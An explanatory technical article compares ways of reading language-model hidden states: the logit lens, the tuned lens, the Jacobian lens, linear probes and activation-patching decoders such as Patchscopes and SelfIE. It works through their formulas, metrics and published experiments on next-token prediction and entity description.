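# Activation-patching decoders compared with the logit lens, the tuned lens and linear probes

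## How the four kinds of readout work

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, changes those numbers layer by layer, and turns the last of them back into text. The intermediate lists, called hidden states or activations, carry the information the model uses to produce its output, but a person who prints one sees only several thousand decimals. A readout converts a hidden state into something a person can read, such as a word, a category or a sentence.

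The logit lens and the tuned lens convert a hidden state into a prediction of the next word. A linear probe is a small classifier that assigns the state to one of several labels the researcher chose beforehand. A patching decoder copies the state into a second run of a language model on a different text, and the researcher reads what that run generates. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) and *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) introduced patching decoders at about the same time, and both present free-text output as an advantage over the lenses and probes. Testing that claim requires comparing tools that differ in their requirements, the amount of computation they apply and the kind of output they give, so the details of how each one works matter more than they would if the tools were similar.

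### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model first looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. In the largest GPT-2, this vector has 1,600 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (48 in that model), and each layer produces a new vector of the same length for every position in the text. The hidden state $h_i^{\ell}$ is the vector for the token at position $i$ after layer $\ell$.

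*Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024), an introduction for lay readers, explains that the state at a given position depends on that position's state one layer down and on the states of earlier tokens, but not on later tokens.

A layer adds to the state and does not replace it. Each layer has two parts: an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position by itself. Write $a_i^k$ and $m_i^k$ for what the attention block and the MLP of layer $k$ contribute at position $i$. Then, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, set it out, the hidden state is a running sum:

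$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{0} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(a_i^{k} + m_i^{k}\right)$$

where $h_i^0$ is the vector from the embedding matrix.

At the top of the stack the model needs a probability for every token that could come next. It multiplies the last hidden state by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, called a logit. The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one:

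$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h^{L})$$

with $L$ for the number of layers. (Most models first rescale $h^L$ by a step called layer normalisation, which the formulas here leave out.) To generate text, the model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the input and runs again.

Training pushes the final-layer hidden state at position $i$ to predict token $i+1$. So somewhere between the first and last layers, a vector that starts out representing the word *States* has to become a prediction that the next word is probably *in*.

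Take the word "States" in "She moved to the United States" as an example, and assume that "United" and "States" are one token each. Suppose a researcher wants to know what a 40-layer model represents at "States" after layer 15. Before the first layer, the vector represents only the token "States", which could belong to many phrases. It can represent the country only after attention has brought in information from "United". The outputs given below for this example are made up to show the form each readout's output takes.

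### The logit lens and the tuned lens

In GPT-2 the embedding matrix, transposed, also serves as the unembedding matrix. The first vector in the stack and the last one therefore both make sense when multiplied by it: the first gives back the input token, and the last gives the prediction. In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist asked, in the post *interpreting GPT*, what happens if one multiplies the vectors in the middle by the same matrix, and named the procedure the logit lens:

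$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h^{\ell}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h^{\ell})$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, show exactly what this leaves out. Let $F_k$ be everything that layer $k$ adds to the state. Since the state is a running sum, the model's final logits are

$$W_U\Big(h^{\ell} + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k\Big)$$

and the logit lens sets the sum over the remaining layers to zero. It gives the prediction the model would make if computation stopped at layer $\ell$. For "States" at layer 15 the output is a ranking of the whole vocabulary, perhaps with "of", "in" and a full stop near the top. "New York" would have no particular reason to appear there, however much the state holds about American cities, unless the text was heading that way.

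It isn't obvious that the logit lens should work. As nostalgebraist points out, a network could perform the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors arbitrarily at each layer. It would make the same predictions, but the logit lens would produce nonsense on it. The post gives two reasons why the lens works on GPT-2 anyway. Each layer only adds to what is already there, so keeping the same coordinates is easier than changing them. The usual training penalty on large weights also favours many small changes spread over the layers over one big change. These are only tendencies, so a model may follow them loosely. According to the post, a hidden state probably also holds information that doesn't show up as scores over tokens.

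Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to repair two faults that follow from this. First, the later layers do not add zero on average, so dropping their contribution shifts the result. A constant vector $b_\ell$ can stand in for the average. Second, the coordinates do drift from layer to layer, and a matrix $A_\ell$ can translate the coordinates of layer $\ell$ into those that the unembedding matrix expects. Together they make an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), with a separate one for each layer:

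$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h^{\ell}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U(A_\ell h^{\ell} + b_\ell)\big)$$

To find $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, one runs ordinary text through the model with its weights frozen. At each position one records the intermediate state and the final distribution $p$, then adjusts the map to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p \,\|\, \mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h^{\ell})\big)\big]$$

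The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\|q) = \sum_v p_v \log(p_v/q_v)$ measures how far the distribution $q$ is from $p$, and is zero when they agree. Belrose and colleagues start training from the identity map, which makes the lens a plain logit lens at first, and take 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The training text needs no labels, because the target is the model's own output. For "States", the tuned lens gives a ranked list of next tokens, as the logit lens does. It estimates the distribution that the model will reach at layer 40.

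Not every "tuned lens" is trained with this objective. In their experiments, Ghandeharioun and colleagues fit the affine map by linear regression, choosing $A$ and $b$ to minimise the squared distance $\|A h^{\ell} + b - h^{L}\|^2$ to the last hidden state. This penalises every error in that state, even those that barely change the next-token probabilities, whereas the original objective penalises only errors that change those probabilities. A weak score for the regression version is therefore weaker evidence against the tuned lens than a weak score for the original would be.

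Barez and colleagues also describe a more recent lens, the Jacobian lens of 2026. Its matrix is an average derivative, which measures how much the last hidden states, at this position and later ones, change when the intermediate state changes slightly. The lens is meant to show which words the intermediate state makes the model more likely to produce, both next and later on. Like the other lenses, it outputs single tokens.

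### The linear probe

A linear probe drops the unembedding matrix and learns a matrix of its own. In the usual form, logistic regression, it computes

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_{\mathrm{probe}}\, h^{\ell} + b_{\mathrm{probe}})$$

A linear probe uses almost the same algebra as the logit lens. The logit lens uses the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which comes with the model and has a row for each token in the vocabulary. For a probe, the researcher chooses a set of labels and trains a new matrix, $W_{\mathrm{probe}}$, on examples, with a row for each label.

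To test whether the state at "States" encodes the country's largest city, a researcher collects sentences that mention countries and runs the model on each. The researcher stores the state at the last token of the country's name after layer 15 and labels it with the correct city. Training adjusts $W_{\mathrm{probe}}$ and $b_{\mathrm{probe}}$ to minimise the prediction error on these pairs, and the researcher then tests the probe on held-out examples. Given the state at "States", the trained probe outputs a probability for each city on the list, such as 0.7 for New York City and 0.1 for Tokyo. Reading the state after layer 16, or predicting the country's currency, requires a separate probe.

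A probe can output only the labels on its list. Ghandeharioun and colleagues use a probe of this kind as their baseline for attributes, and take the distinct answers in the training set as its labels. If no training example has New York City as its answer, the probe cannot output that answer, whatever the hidden state contains. Yes-or-no questions avoid this problem because any sensible training set contains both labels.

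Because the labels come from outside the model, a probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. Barez and colleagues note that the probe may pick up a feature that only correlates with the property, or that the property may be present in the state even though no later layer uses it. High accuracy therefore shows that the property can be decoded from the state, but not that the model relies on it. A common check is the control task, in which the researcher gives the inputs random labels, retrains the probe, and subtracts its accuracy on these labels from its accuracy on the real task. A large difference suggests that the probe is reading the state and not just memorising examples. Belrose and colleagues give this problem as a reason for training the tuned lens on the model's own predictions, so that the map has no outside labels to learn.

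### Patching decoders

A patching decoder requires no training. It replaces the hidden state of one word in a text with a hidden state from somewhere else, then uses the language model's existing ability to continue the text. For the largest city of the United States, the steps are as follows.

1. Run the model on the source prompt, "She moved to the United States", and store the hidden state at "States" after the source layer, here layer 15.
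2. Start a second run on a target prompt that contains a placeholder. Ghandeharioun and colleagues use "The largest city in x", with "x" as the placeholder.
3. When this run reaches the target layer, overwrite the hidden state at "x" with the stored one.
4. Let the remaining layers run. Their attention blocks now combine the stored state with "The largest city in", as they would if the text had named the country at that point.
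5. Read off the next token, append it, and repeat with the stored state still in place, until there is enough text to judge.

The continuation might be "is New York City, with a population of". To ask about the currency, one changes only the target prompt.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues describe every such procedure with one notation. The hidden state under inspection comes from a source prompt $S$, a position $i$, a model $M$ and a layer $\ell$. Five further choices define a Patchscope:

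$$(T,\; i^*,\; f,\; M^*,\; \ell^*)$$

Here $T$ is the target prompt, $i^*$ the position of the placeholder in it, $f$ a function to apply to the state before inserting it, $M^*$ the model that runs the target prompt, and $\ell^*$ the target layer. If $\bar{h}$ stands for the hidden states of the second run, the patch itself is the assignment

$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell})$$

In the example, $T$ is "The largest city in x", $i^*$ is its last position, $f$ is the identity (it leaves the state unchanged), and $M^*$ is the same model as $M$.

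The logit lens is the special case of activation patching in which $M^* = M$, $f$ is the identity, and the target layer is the last one, $\ell^* = L^*$. The patch replaces the final hidden state with $h_i^{\ell}$. No layers remain to run, so the model multiplies this vector by $W_U$ and applies the softmax, which gives $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U h_i^{\ell})$. The target prompt doesn't affect the result, because its other words could influence position $i^*$ only through attention in a later layer, and there is none. Replacing the identity with an affine $f$ gives the tuned lens. The linear probe doesn't fit this scheme because it has its own output matrix and labels, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues give no configuration for it.

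So the step from a lens to a patching decoder consists in moving the target layer down, which puts part of the model back to work on the state and makes the wording of the target prompt count. Three kinds of target prompt do most of the work in their experiments:

- A token-identity prompt, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", shows a pattern of repetition, so that the model repeats whatever the patched state stands for.
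- An attribute prompt, such as "The largest city in x", asks for one fact about the patched entity.
- A description prompt gives a few names with short descriptions ("Syria: Country in the Middle East", and so on) and ends in the placeholder, so that the model describes the entity.

Patching "States" into the description prompt might yield "Country in North America", or perhaps something about states in general if the source layer is very low.

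The target layer is also a free choice. One hidden state yields one output per target layer, so researchers need a rule for picking among them. Hussein and colleagues suggest starting with the same layer as the source, or an earlier one when the aim is longer free text. One reason to patch early is what they call placeholder contamination. If the patch comes at layer 15 of the second run, the layers below it have already processed an ordinary "x", and every token after the placeholder can attend to those leftover states. Patching near the bottom leaves little of "x" behind. Putting the placeholder at the end of the prompt also helps, because then only the generated tokens come after it.

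The second model can differ from the first. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also patch states from a smaller model into a larger one of the same family. This may require $f$ to be a learned affine map, in which case the method is no longer training-free.

Only one vector passes from the first run to the second, so nothing else in the source prompt can have contributed to a correct output, but the second model's weights can. The state for "States" may already contain New York City, or it may contain only the identity of the country, with the layers above the patch supplying the city as they would if someone typed "The largest city in the United States". Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only that the information "can be decoded from the patched representation via the post-patching computation". A linear probe has no facts to draw on beyond its training examples, which complicates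 any direct comparison between probes and patching decoders.

SelfIE applies the same idea with one general-purpose prompt. A chat model can repeat or summarise a passage on request, so Chen and colleagues put hidden states where the passage would be. In its simplest form, the prompt is a placeholder followed by "Please repeat the previous message". In most of their experiments, on the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2, the user's turn is the placeholder repeated five times, and the model's reply already begins with "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". They overwrite all five placeholders with the same hidden state at layer 3, whichever layer it came from, and let the model finish the sentence. In Patchscopes notation, $f$ is the identity, $M^* = M$, $\ell^* = 3$, and $i^*$ covers five positions. Chen and colleagues hypothesise that even a state from layer 60 should make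 sense at layer 3, because all layers write to the same running sum and so may share one code.

The summary for "States" might read "The United States is a country in North America". How much of that came from the hidden state? Once the model has generated "The United States is a country in", the rest follows from the words alone. Chen and colleagues therefore compute a relevancy score for each generated token $t_j$, given the interpretation prompt $I$ and the tokens before it:

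$$P(t_j \mid I, t_{<j}, h) - P(t_j \mid I, t_{<j})$$

The first probability is with the state patched in, the second without it. In the example "United" should score high and "America" near zero.

Trained decoders keep the second run but fine-tune the model that carries it out. Pan and colleagues named the task of answering open-ended questions about hidden states LatentQA. Their method, Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), fine-tunes a language model on triples of a hidden state, a question and the correct answer. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) apply the method to a broader mix of tasks in *Activation Oracles*, which is also their name for the resulting models. Their prompt contains the source layer, a "?" placeholder for each hidden state, and then the question. After the second layer, they rescale each hidden state $v$ to the length of the placeholder's own state $h$ and add it to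 $h$ instead of overwriting $h$: $h' = h + \|h\|\, v/\|v\|$. They treat Patchscopes as the untrained version of this method.

| Readout | Training data | Labels fixed in advance | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | No, but limited to the model's vocabulary | One token (a ranking of next tokens) |
| Tuned lens | Unlabelled text, with one map to fit per layer | No, but limited to the model's vocabulary | One token (a ranking of next tokens) |
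| Linear probe | Labelled hidden states, for each property and layer | Yes | One class |
| Patching decoder (Patchscopes, SelfIE) | None, unless $f$ is a learned map | No | Free text, or one token |
| Trained decoder (LIT, Activation Oracles) | Hidden states with questions and answers | No | Free text |

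## Predicting the next token from an intermediate layer

The logit lens and the tuned lens both output a ranking of next tokens, so next-token prediction is the task that suits them best. Ghandeharioun and colleagues nevertheless report that a patching decoder outperforms both lenses on this task at most layers. They wanted to know how early in the computation a model's next token is determined. If a readout at layer 15 of 40 gives the token that the model later produces, that token may already be determined by layer 15.

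### The Patchscopes experiment

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B, Vicuna 13B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 12B. Vicuna is the original Llama fine-tuned on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared. The text came from the Pile, a large public dataset also used to train GPT-J and Pythia. They took 12,000 random samples, used 10,000 to fit the affine maps and kept 2,000 for testing. They cut each sample off at a random point so that the last token's position varied.

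Each readout receives the hidden state of that last token from layer $\ell$ and has to predict the token that the model ranks first after its final layer, rather than the one that came next in the sample.

The patching decoder in this experiment is the token-identity Patchscope. Its target prompt has the form "tok1 → tok1; tok2 → tok2; ...; tokk", where the tokens are random and k is a random number between 1 and 10. The last token is the placeholder. The decoder always patches the state into the same layer it came from, and the readout is the most probable next token.

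A repetition prompt can work for prediction because the state at the last token shifts from representing the current token to representing the next one at higher layers. A model that repeats what the state represents will therefore output the prediction only if the state comes from a high enough layer. At low layers, the format may even make predictions worse. Each word in the demonstrations comes just before or just after an arrow, so if the state still represents an ordinary word, the natural next token is another arrow.

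### Precision@1 and surprisal

Write $p$ for the model's final distribution over next tokens and $q$ for the distribution that the readout gives. The readout's top token is $\hat{t} = \arg\max_t q_t$. Precision@1 is the share of the $n$ test samples in which this is also the model's top token:

$$\text{precision@1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_t q_t^{(s)} = \arg\max_t p_t^{(s)}\Big]$$

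Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model, not the readout, gives to the readout's top token:

$$\text{surprisal} = -\log p_{\hat{t}}$$

A good readout has high precision@1 and low average surprisal.

Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens, and after "She moved to the United States" the model's final probabilities are 0.50 for "in", 0.40 for a full stop, 0.07 for "and" and 0.03 for "with". A readout scores 1 on precision@1 if it ranks "in" first, and 0 if it ranks any other token first. Its surprisal is $-\ln 0.50 = 0.69$ if its top token is "in", 0.92 if it is the full stop, 2.66 if it is "and" and 3.51 if it is "with".

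Precision@1 therefore scores the full stop, which was nearly the model's top prediction, no better than "with". Surprisal distinguishes the two, but its best possible value varies. Even a perfect readout gets 0.69 here rather than 0, because the model gives its top token a probability of only about one half.

Both metrics use only the top token of the readout's distribution. This can reverse a ranking, as in these three made-up readouts of the same state. The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's distribution, which the original tuned lens learns to minimise.

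| Readout | Probabilities for "in", ".", "and", "with" | Precision@1 | Surprisal | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0.50, 0.40, 0.07, 0.03 | 1 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Overconfident | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1 | 0.69 | 1.31 |
| Near copy | 0.44, 0.46, 0.07, 0.03 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.008 |

The overconfident readout scores 1 on precision@1, even though it misses the model's uncertainty between "in" and a full stop. The near copy's distribution almost matches the model's, but it scores 0 because its top token is different.

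### Results by depth

All the readouts did badly below layer 10. The token-identity Patchscope scored about the same as the logit lens, and the affine map did slightly better than both. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that the map's training explains the difference. They had expected low scores at this depth because the model is still combining each token with the words around it in these layers.

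From layer 10 upward, the Patchscope beat both baselines on all four models, with a gain of "up to 98%" in layers 18 to 22. *Patchscopes* doesn't specify which baseline or metric the 98% refers to, or whether it is relative. If it refers to precision@1, it is almost certainly relative, which would mean the Patchscope was right about twice as often as the baseline. A gain of 98 percentage points would require the Patchscope to be right at least 98% of the time at a layer where the baseline was right at most 2% of the time. If the gain is relative, the baseline was right at most about half the time at the layer with the largest gain.

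The same layer number also corresponds to a different relative depth in each model. GPT-J has 28 layers and Llama 2 13B has 40, so layers 18 to 22 are in the upper part of GPT-J but around the middle of Llama 2 13B. The advantage has to disappear at the last layer, because its state is already the final hidden state, and patching or projecting it returns the model's own prediction.

The choice of random tokens in the prompt had little effect. On Llama 2, five other random series of demonstrations, of varying length, gave similar scores, especially in the upper layers.

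The method also worked between models of different sizes, with a learned affine map to translate the states. Precision@1 reached 0.7 when patching from Vicuna 7B into Vicuna 13B, and 0.8 from Pythia 6.9B into Pythia 12B. Patching into an early layer of the larger model, which leaves most of its layers to process the state, worked best.

### What the remaining layers contribute

Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that patching uses more computation than the lenses do. A state taken from layer 10 of Llama 2 passes through 30 more layers after the patch, all of which the lenses skip.

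Where the logit lens drops what those layers would have added to the running sum, the patched run puts other contributions in their place and ends with

$$\tilde{h}^{L} = h^{\ell} + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}\left(\tilde{a}^{k} + \tilde{m}^{k}\right)$$

where the tildes mark what the attention blocks and MLPs add in the second run. These MLPs have the same weights as before and start from the same vector, so they can continue much of the original computation. The attention blocks can't, because the source text is gone. They bring in information from the demonstrations instead.

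If the patched run still gives the right token, the model probably needed little more from the source text after layer $\ell$. It may not have computed the answer by then, because the layers above the patch can supply it, as they could supply New York City in the earlier example. The logit lens skips those layers, so it is likely to rank the answer first only if the state already represents the answer in a form close to the output.

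Ghandeharioun and colleagues conclude that hidden states in early layers mostly "carry the prediction information regardless of their context". This is a fair description if "carry" means that the rest of the network can compute the prediction from the state. It is too strong as an answer to their original question of how early the model reaches its prediction. The patching curve shows roughly when the hidden state contains the information from the text that the prediction requires. The lens curves show when the prediction is in a form that the unembedding matrix can decode, either directly or after an affine map. The first can happen many layers before the second, so a gap between the curves is to be expected even if all three readouts worked perfectly.

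Both the extra layers and the demonstrations could contribute to the lead, and an ablation on Llama 2 helps separate their effects. Ghandeharioun and colleagues replaced the demonstrations with padding tokens, which have no content, and patched the state into a single token at the end, using enough padding to keep that token at its original position. The state still passed through all the remaining layers, but the scores were lower overall than with the demonstrations. This is evidence that the demonstrations contribute to the lead, but it is limited because a long row of padding is itself unusual input and could disturb the model. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also describe the difference only in general terms, so it is hard to tell how much of the lead comes from each cause.

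### The tuned-lens baseline

Another problem with the tuned lens comparison is that the baseline is the least-squares version, not the original. In their conference slides, Ghandeharioun and colleagues label it "Affine mapping" and credit it to an earlier paper by Din and colleagues on skipping layers.

Before the unembedding step, most models normalise the last hidden state, which removes its overall length. A predicted vector with the right direction but half the right length therefore gives almost the same token probabilities as the correct one. Least squares still counts the difference in length as a large error, and reducing that error can make the fit less accurate elsewhere.

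The amount of training data may matter even more. GPT-J's hidden states have 4,096 entries, so each entry of the output depends on 4,096 coefficients and a constant. Ghandeharioun and colleagues estimate these from 10,000 examples, each with one pair of states, which gives fewer than 2.5 examples per coefficient. Belrose and colleagues trained theirs on roughly 65 million tokens.

Standard regression theory gives an idea of the cost. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed, a least-squares fit with $d$ inputs and $n$ examples has an expected squared error on new data of

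$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{d}{n - d - 1}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the error of the best possible linear map. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $n = 10{,}000$ the bracket comes to 1.69, so the fitted map has about 69% more error than the best one. The 13-billion-parameter Llama models have 5,120 entries per state, and for them the error roughly doubles. Real hidden states aren't normally distributed, so these figures only show the scale of the problem. But they suggest that a good part of the baseline's error could come from too little data and not from any limit of affine maps.

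This doesn't affect the comparison with the logit lens, which has no parameters to fit, so the lead over the logit lens is the more solid of the two results. A tuned lens trained with the original objective and enough data would probably close some of the remaining gap, but the published numbers aren't enough to tell how much. Precision@1 also doesn't measure how well the tuned lens predicts the rest of the distribution, which it is trained to do.

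No one appears to have published a rerun of the comparison with a properly trained tuned lens, or on models newer than these four. A rerun would take modest work, because the open-source Patchscopes library obvs already includes the token-identity readout, the logit lens, precision at k (precision@1 extended to the top k tokens) and surprisal.

### Future Lens: patching against better-trained linear maps

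An experiment in *Future Lens* gives some idea of how patching does against linear maps with more data. Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked whether a single hidden state in GPT-J contains tokens beyond the next one. For example, after "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model's next token is "New", followed by "York" and "City". They use $N=0$ for the next token, $N=1$ for the one after it, and so on up to $N=3$.

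They compared two linear maps with two forms of patching:

- One linear map goes straight from the hidden state to scores for all 50,400 tokens in the vocabulary.
- The other extends the tuned lens. It predicts the last-layer hidden state at the future position, and the model's own output head turns that into token scores.
- The fixed-prompt method patches the state into the last token of a generic prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", at the layer it came from.
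- The learned-prompt method does the same with ten trained vectors in place of the words. Each layer has its own set, and the model's weights stay frozen.

The linear maps were trained on 100,000 examples and the learned prompts on 10,000. For GPT-J, the formula above gives an excess error of about 4% with 100,000 examples, compared with 69% in the Patchscopes experiment. The test set had 1,000 positions, all ones where GPT-J's top next token was correct, so it favours easy text.

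Pal and colleagues report the following accuracies (precision@1, in per cent), each from the method's best layer:

| Readout | $N=0$ | $N=1$ | $N=2$ | $N=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prompt | 97.0 | 48.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 |
| Fixed prompt | 97.0 | 20.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| Linear map to hidden state | 98.0 | 29.2 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Linear map to vocabulary | 85.7 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 14.7 |

Patching and the lenses tie in the $N=0$ column. This doesn't settle much about how they compare, because accuracy at $N=0$ is highest at the last layer, where there is almost nothing left to predict. The Patchscopes result concerns earlier layers.

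At $N=1$ the best layers are in the middle of the network, and results there depend on the prompt. The generic prompts did worse than both linear maps and hardly better than a bigram model, which predicts from the frequencies of token pairs and reached 20.1%. The learned prompts reached 48.4%, peaking at layer 14 of 28. Each had only about 41,000 trained parameters, compared with almost 17 million in the linear map to the hidden state. Both kinds of prompt used the same layers above the patch, so the extra computation in those layers isn't enough by itself for a good score, and a low patching score may just mean that the prompt was poor.

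At $N=1$, the fixed prompts have a surprisal of 8.8 and the linear map to the hidden state has 14.1, so the fixed prompts do better on this metric although they are right less often. This is because GPT-J gives some probability to the fixed prompts' wrong answers but tends to give almost none to the linear map's.

For $N=1$ and beyond, the patching methods have an advantage unrelated to the hidden state, because Pal and colleagues define the patched run so that it also receives the intervening tokens as text. To predict "York", it has the hidden state and the word "New". To predict "City", it has the state and "New York". The linear maps have only the state. This would explain why the fixed prompts get better with distance, from 20.8% to 36.5%, while the linear maps get worse. One would expect accuracy to fall with distance if it came from the state alone. A run with the same prompt and intervening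 tokens but no patched state would have shown how much the text contributes. The closest baseline that Pal and colleagues report is the bigram model, which covers only $N=1$.

For this reason the learned prompts' lead of 19 points over the best linear map at $N=1$ probably overstates what they read from the state, though some of the lead is likely to be real. At layer 14 it was largest when the last token of the source text was longer or was a lowercase token that begins a word. Pal and colleagues suggest that the state contains information about how to continue such text, but in a form that a linear map can't use. They checked whether the results came mainly from long names, which would be easy to complete, and found slightly lower accuracy on multi-token names (44% at $N=1$) than overall. The learned prompts' accuracy at $N=1$ also closely followed the model's confidence, rising from 26%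 when confidence was below 30% to 95% when it was above 90%, so a researcher can tell to some extent which outputs to trust.

All of this comes from one model, and Pal and colleagues list that among the limitations.

### The Jacobian lens

Researchers have also continued to improve the lenses. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens at Anthropic in July 2026. Like the tuned lens, it applies one matrix per layer before the unembedding step, but it obtains the matrix without fitting it to any target. For each layer they compute

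$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h^{L}_{t'}}{\partial h^{\ell}_{t}}\right]$$

They average the derivative over all positions $t$, over the same and all later positions $t'$, and over 1,000 prompts of ordinary text. The readout is then

$$\mathrm{JacobianLens}(h^{\ell}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h^{\ell})\big)$$

where norm is the model's final normalisation. A tuned lens can exploit any correlation between the intermediate state and the output. The Jacobian lens only uses effects that the state has on the output through the model's own layers, to a linear approximation.

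Gurnee and colleagues claim that their lens finds meaningful content in earlier layers where the logit lens gives unreadable results, although its output in roughly the first third of the network is still mostly noise. This claim is separate from precision@1, because the lens also picks up words that the model may say only later. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five and "introspect deeply". At intermediate layers, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. It switched to the predicted next token only in the last few layers. Precision@1 would count "halfway" as a mistake, although the word describes well where the model was in the task.

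*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* calls the paper's quantitative comparisons persuasive and adds that the Jacobian lens seems to work well with as few as ten prompts of 128 tokens. In an independent replication, however, the Jacobian lens did worse than the plain logit lens at every layer tested in GPT-2 small and at all but one in GPT-2 medium. The replication scored each lens by how highly the lens ranked the model's own top next token.

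The replication computed the matrices from at most 150 text sequences, compared with 1,000 prompts in the original. If ten prompts are enough, the smaller sample can't fully explain the Jacobian lens's poor results. The choice of model is a more likely explanation, because the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, which leaves little for a correction to fix. The models are also far smaller than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ranking the next token is the wrong test for the Jacobian lens, but it also lost when the replication scored tokens up to five positions ahead. That result counts more heavily against it because its matrix averages over later positions. However, this second test covered only one layer of GPT-2 small and a single comparison on GPT-2 medium.

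## Describing entities, words and documents

The lenses can compete with patching decoders on next-token prediction because the answer is one token long. Many other things a hidden state might represent don't fit into one token. The state at "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales" may stand for a particular person, but no single token means her, and a probe could identify her only if she was among its labels. Patching decoders produce free text, which has neither limit. Researchers have used them to get information about famous people, rare words, the unstated middle step of a question and whole documents from hidden states, though they seldom ran a lens or a probe on the same items.

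### The entity-description experiment

Ghandeharioun and colleagues wanted to know by which layer a model has combined the tokens of a name into one entity. They took the 200 most popular and the 200 least popular entities from PopQA, a question-answering dataset that records how popular each entity is. The source prompt was the name alone, and the target prompt was the description prompt, with three demonstrations (Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung) followed by the placeholder "x". They stored the state of the name's last token after each of the first 10 layers of Vicuna 13B, patched it into the same layer of the run on the target prompt, and compared the generated text with a short description from Wikipedia.

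Their main metric was RougeL, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, not necessarily side by side. If this sequence has $c$ words, the generated text $g$ words and the reference $r$ words, the usual form of the score is

$$P = \frac{c}{g}, \qquad R = \frac{c}{r}, \qquad \text{RougeL} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

RougeL is a crude measure of whether a description is right. If the reference for Will Smith is "American actor", the output "American actor and rapper" scores 0.67. The false output "American politician" scores 0.5 because it shares the word "American", and the true output "Star of Men in Black" scores 0. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also used a metric that compares sentence embeddings, which gives some credit for paraphrases, and found similar trends.

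Scores rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell. Rare entities scored much lower than popular ones at all depths. This could mean that the model doesn't combine the parts of a rare name into one representation, or that it does but has stored too little information about the entity to describe it. The score can't distinguish between these explanations, because the facts in the description have to come from the second run.

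The quality of a description also depends on the model that receives the patched state. States from Vicuna 7B generally gave better descriptions when patched into Vicuna 13B than into Vicuna 7B itself. The source states were the same in both cases, so the improvement must come from the larger model or from the learned map between the two models. With Pythia, the smaller model gave better descriptions than the larger one, and patching from small to large helped less.

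"Diana, Princess of Wales" is their main example. The patched state always comes from the last token, "Wales".

- From layers 1 and 2, the output is "Country in the United Kingdom", and from layer 3 "Country in Europe". Both describe Wales, in a form that resembles the demonstration for Syria.
- From layer 4, the output describes a title held by queens and female sovereigns. Attention seems to have brought in "Princess".
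- From layer 5, it describes the title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales, which fits "Princess of Wales" but no particular holder.
- From layer 6, it names Diana, gives the years of her birth and death, and mentions her marriage to Prince Charles and her humanitarian work.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues interpret this as the last token gradually incorporating more distant words. The example fits that interpretation but doesn't prove the last step, because Diana is probably the best-known Princess of Wales in the training data, and a state that held only the title might also lead the model to her name. A less famous holder of the title would be a better test.

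Other names follow the same pattern, but at different layers. Vicuna 13B describes James Bond correctly from layer 2 and Will Smith from layer 3. For "Alexander the Great", Pythia 12B produces Great Britain from layer 1, the Wall Street Crash of 1929 from layer 2, and the ancient ruler only from layer 5. Some early outputs continue the patched word as text instead of describing it, as a language model normally does with a word at the end of its input. From layer 1 of "Will Smith", for example, Vicuna generates "sonian" and then describes the museum in Washington.

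### Placeholder contamination

For "Paris Hilton", Vicuna 13B describes the hotel chain from layers 2 to 4 and the socialite from layers 5 and 6. From layer 7 it describes the letter in the target prompt instead, generating "Placeholder for a variable or concept" and, from layer 10, "x is a placeholder".

The cause is that later tokens can still attend to the unpatched states of "x" in the layers up to the target layer. A patch at layer 2 leaves two such layers, and a patch at layer 10 leaves ten. The first generated token is unaffected because the model computes it at the placeholder's position, where the patch has replaced the state of "x". The token-identity Patchscope needs only this one token, so it avoids the problem even at high layers.

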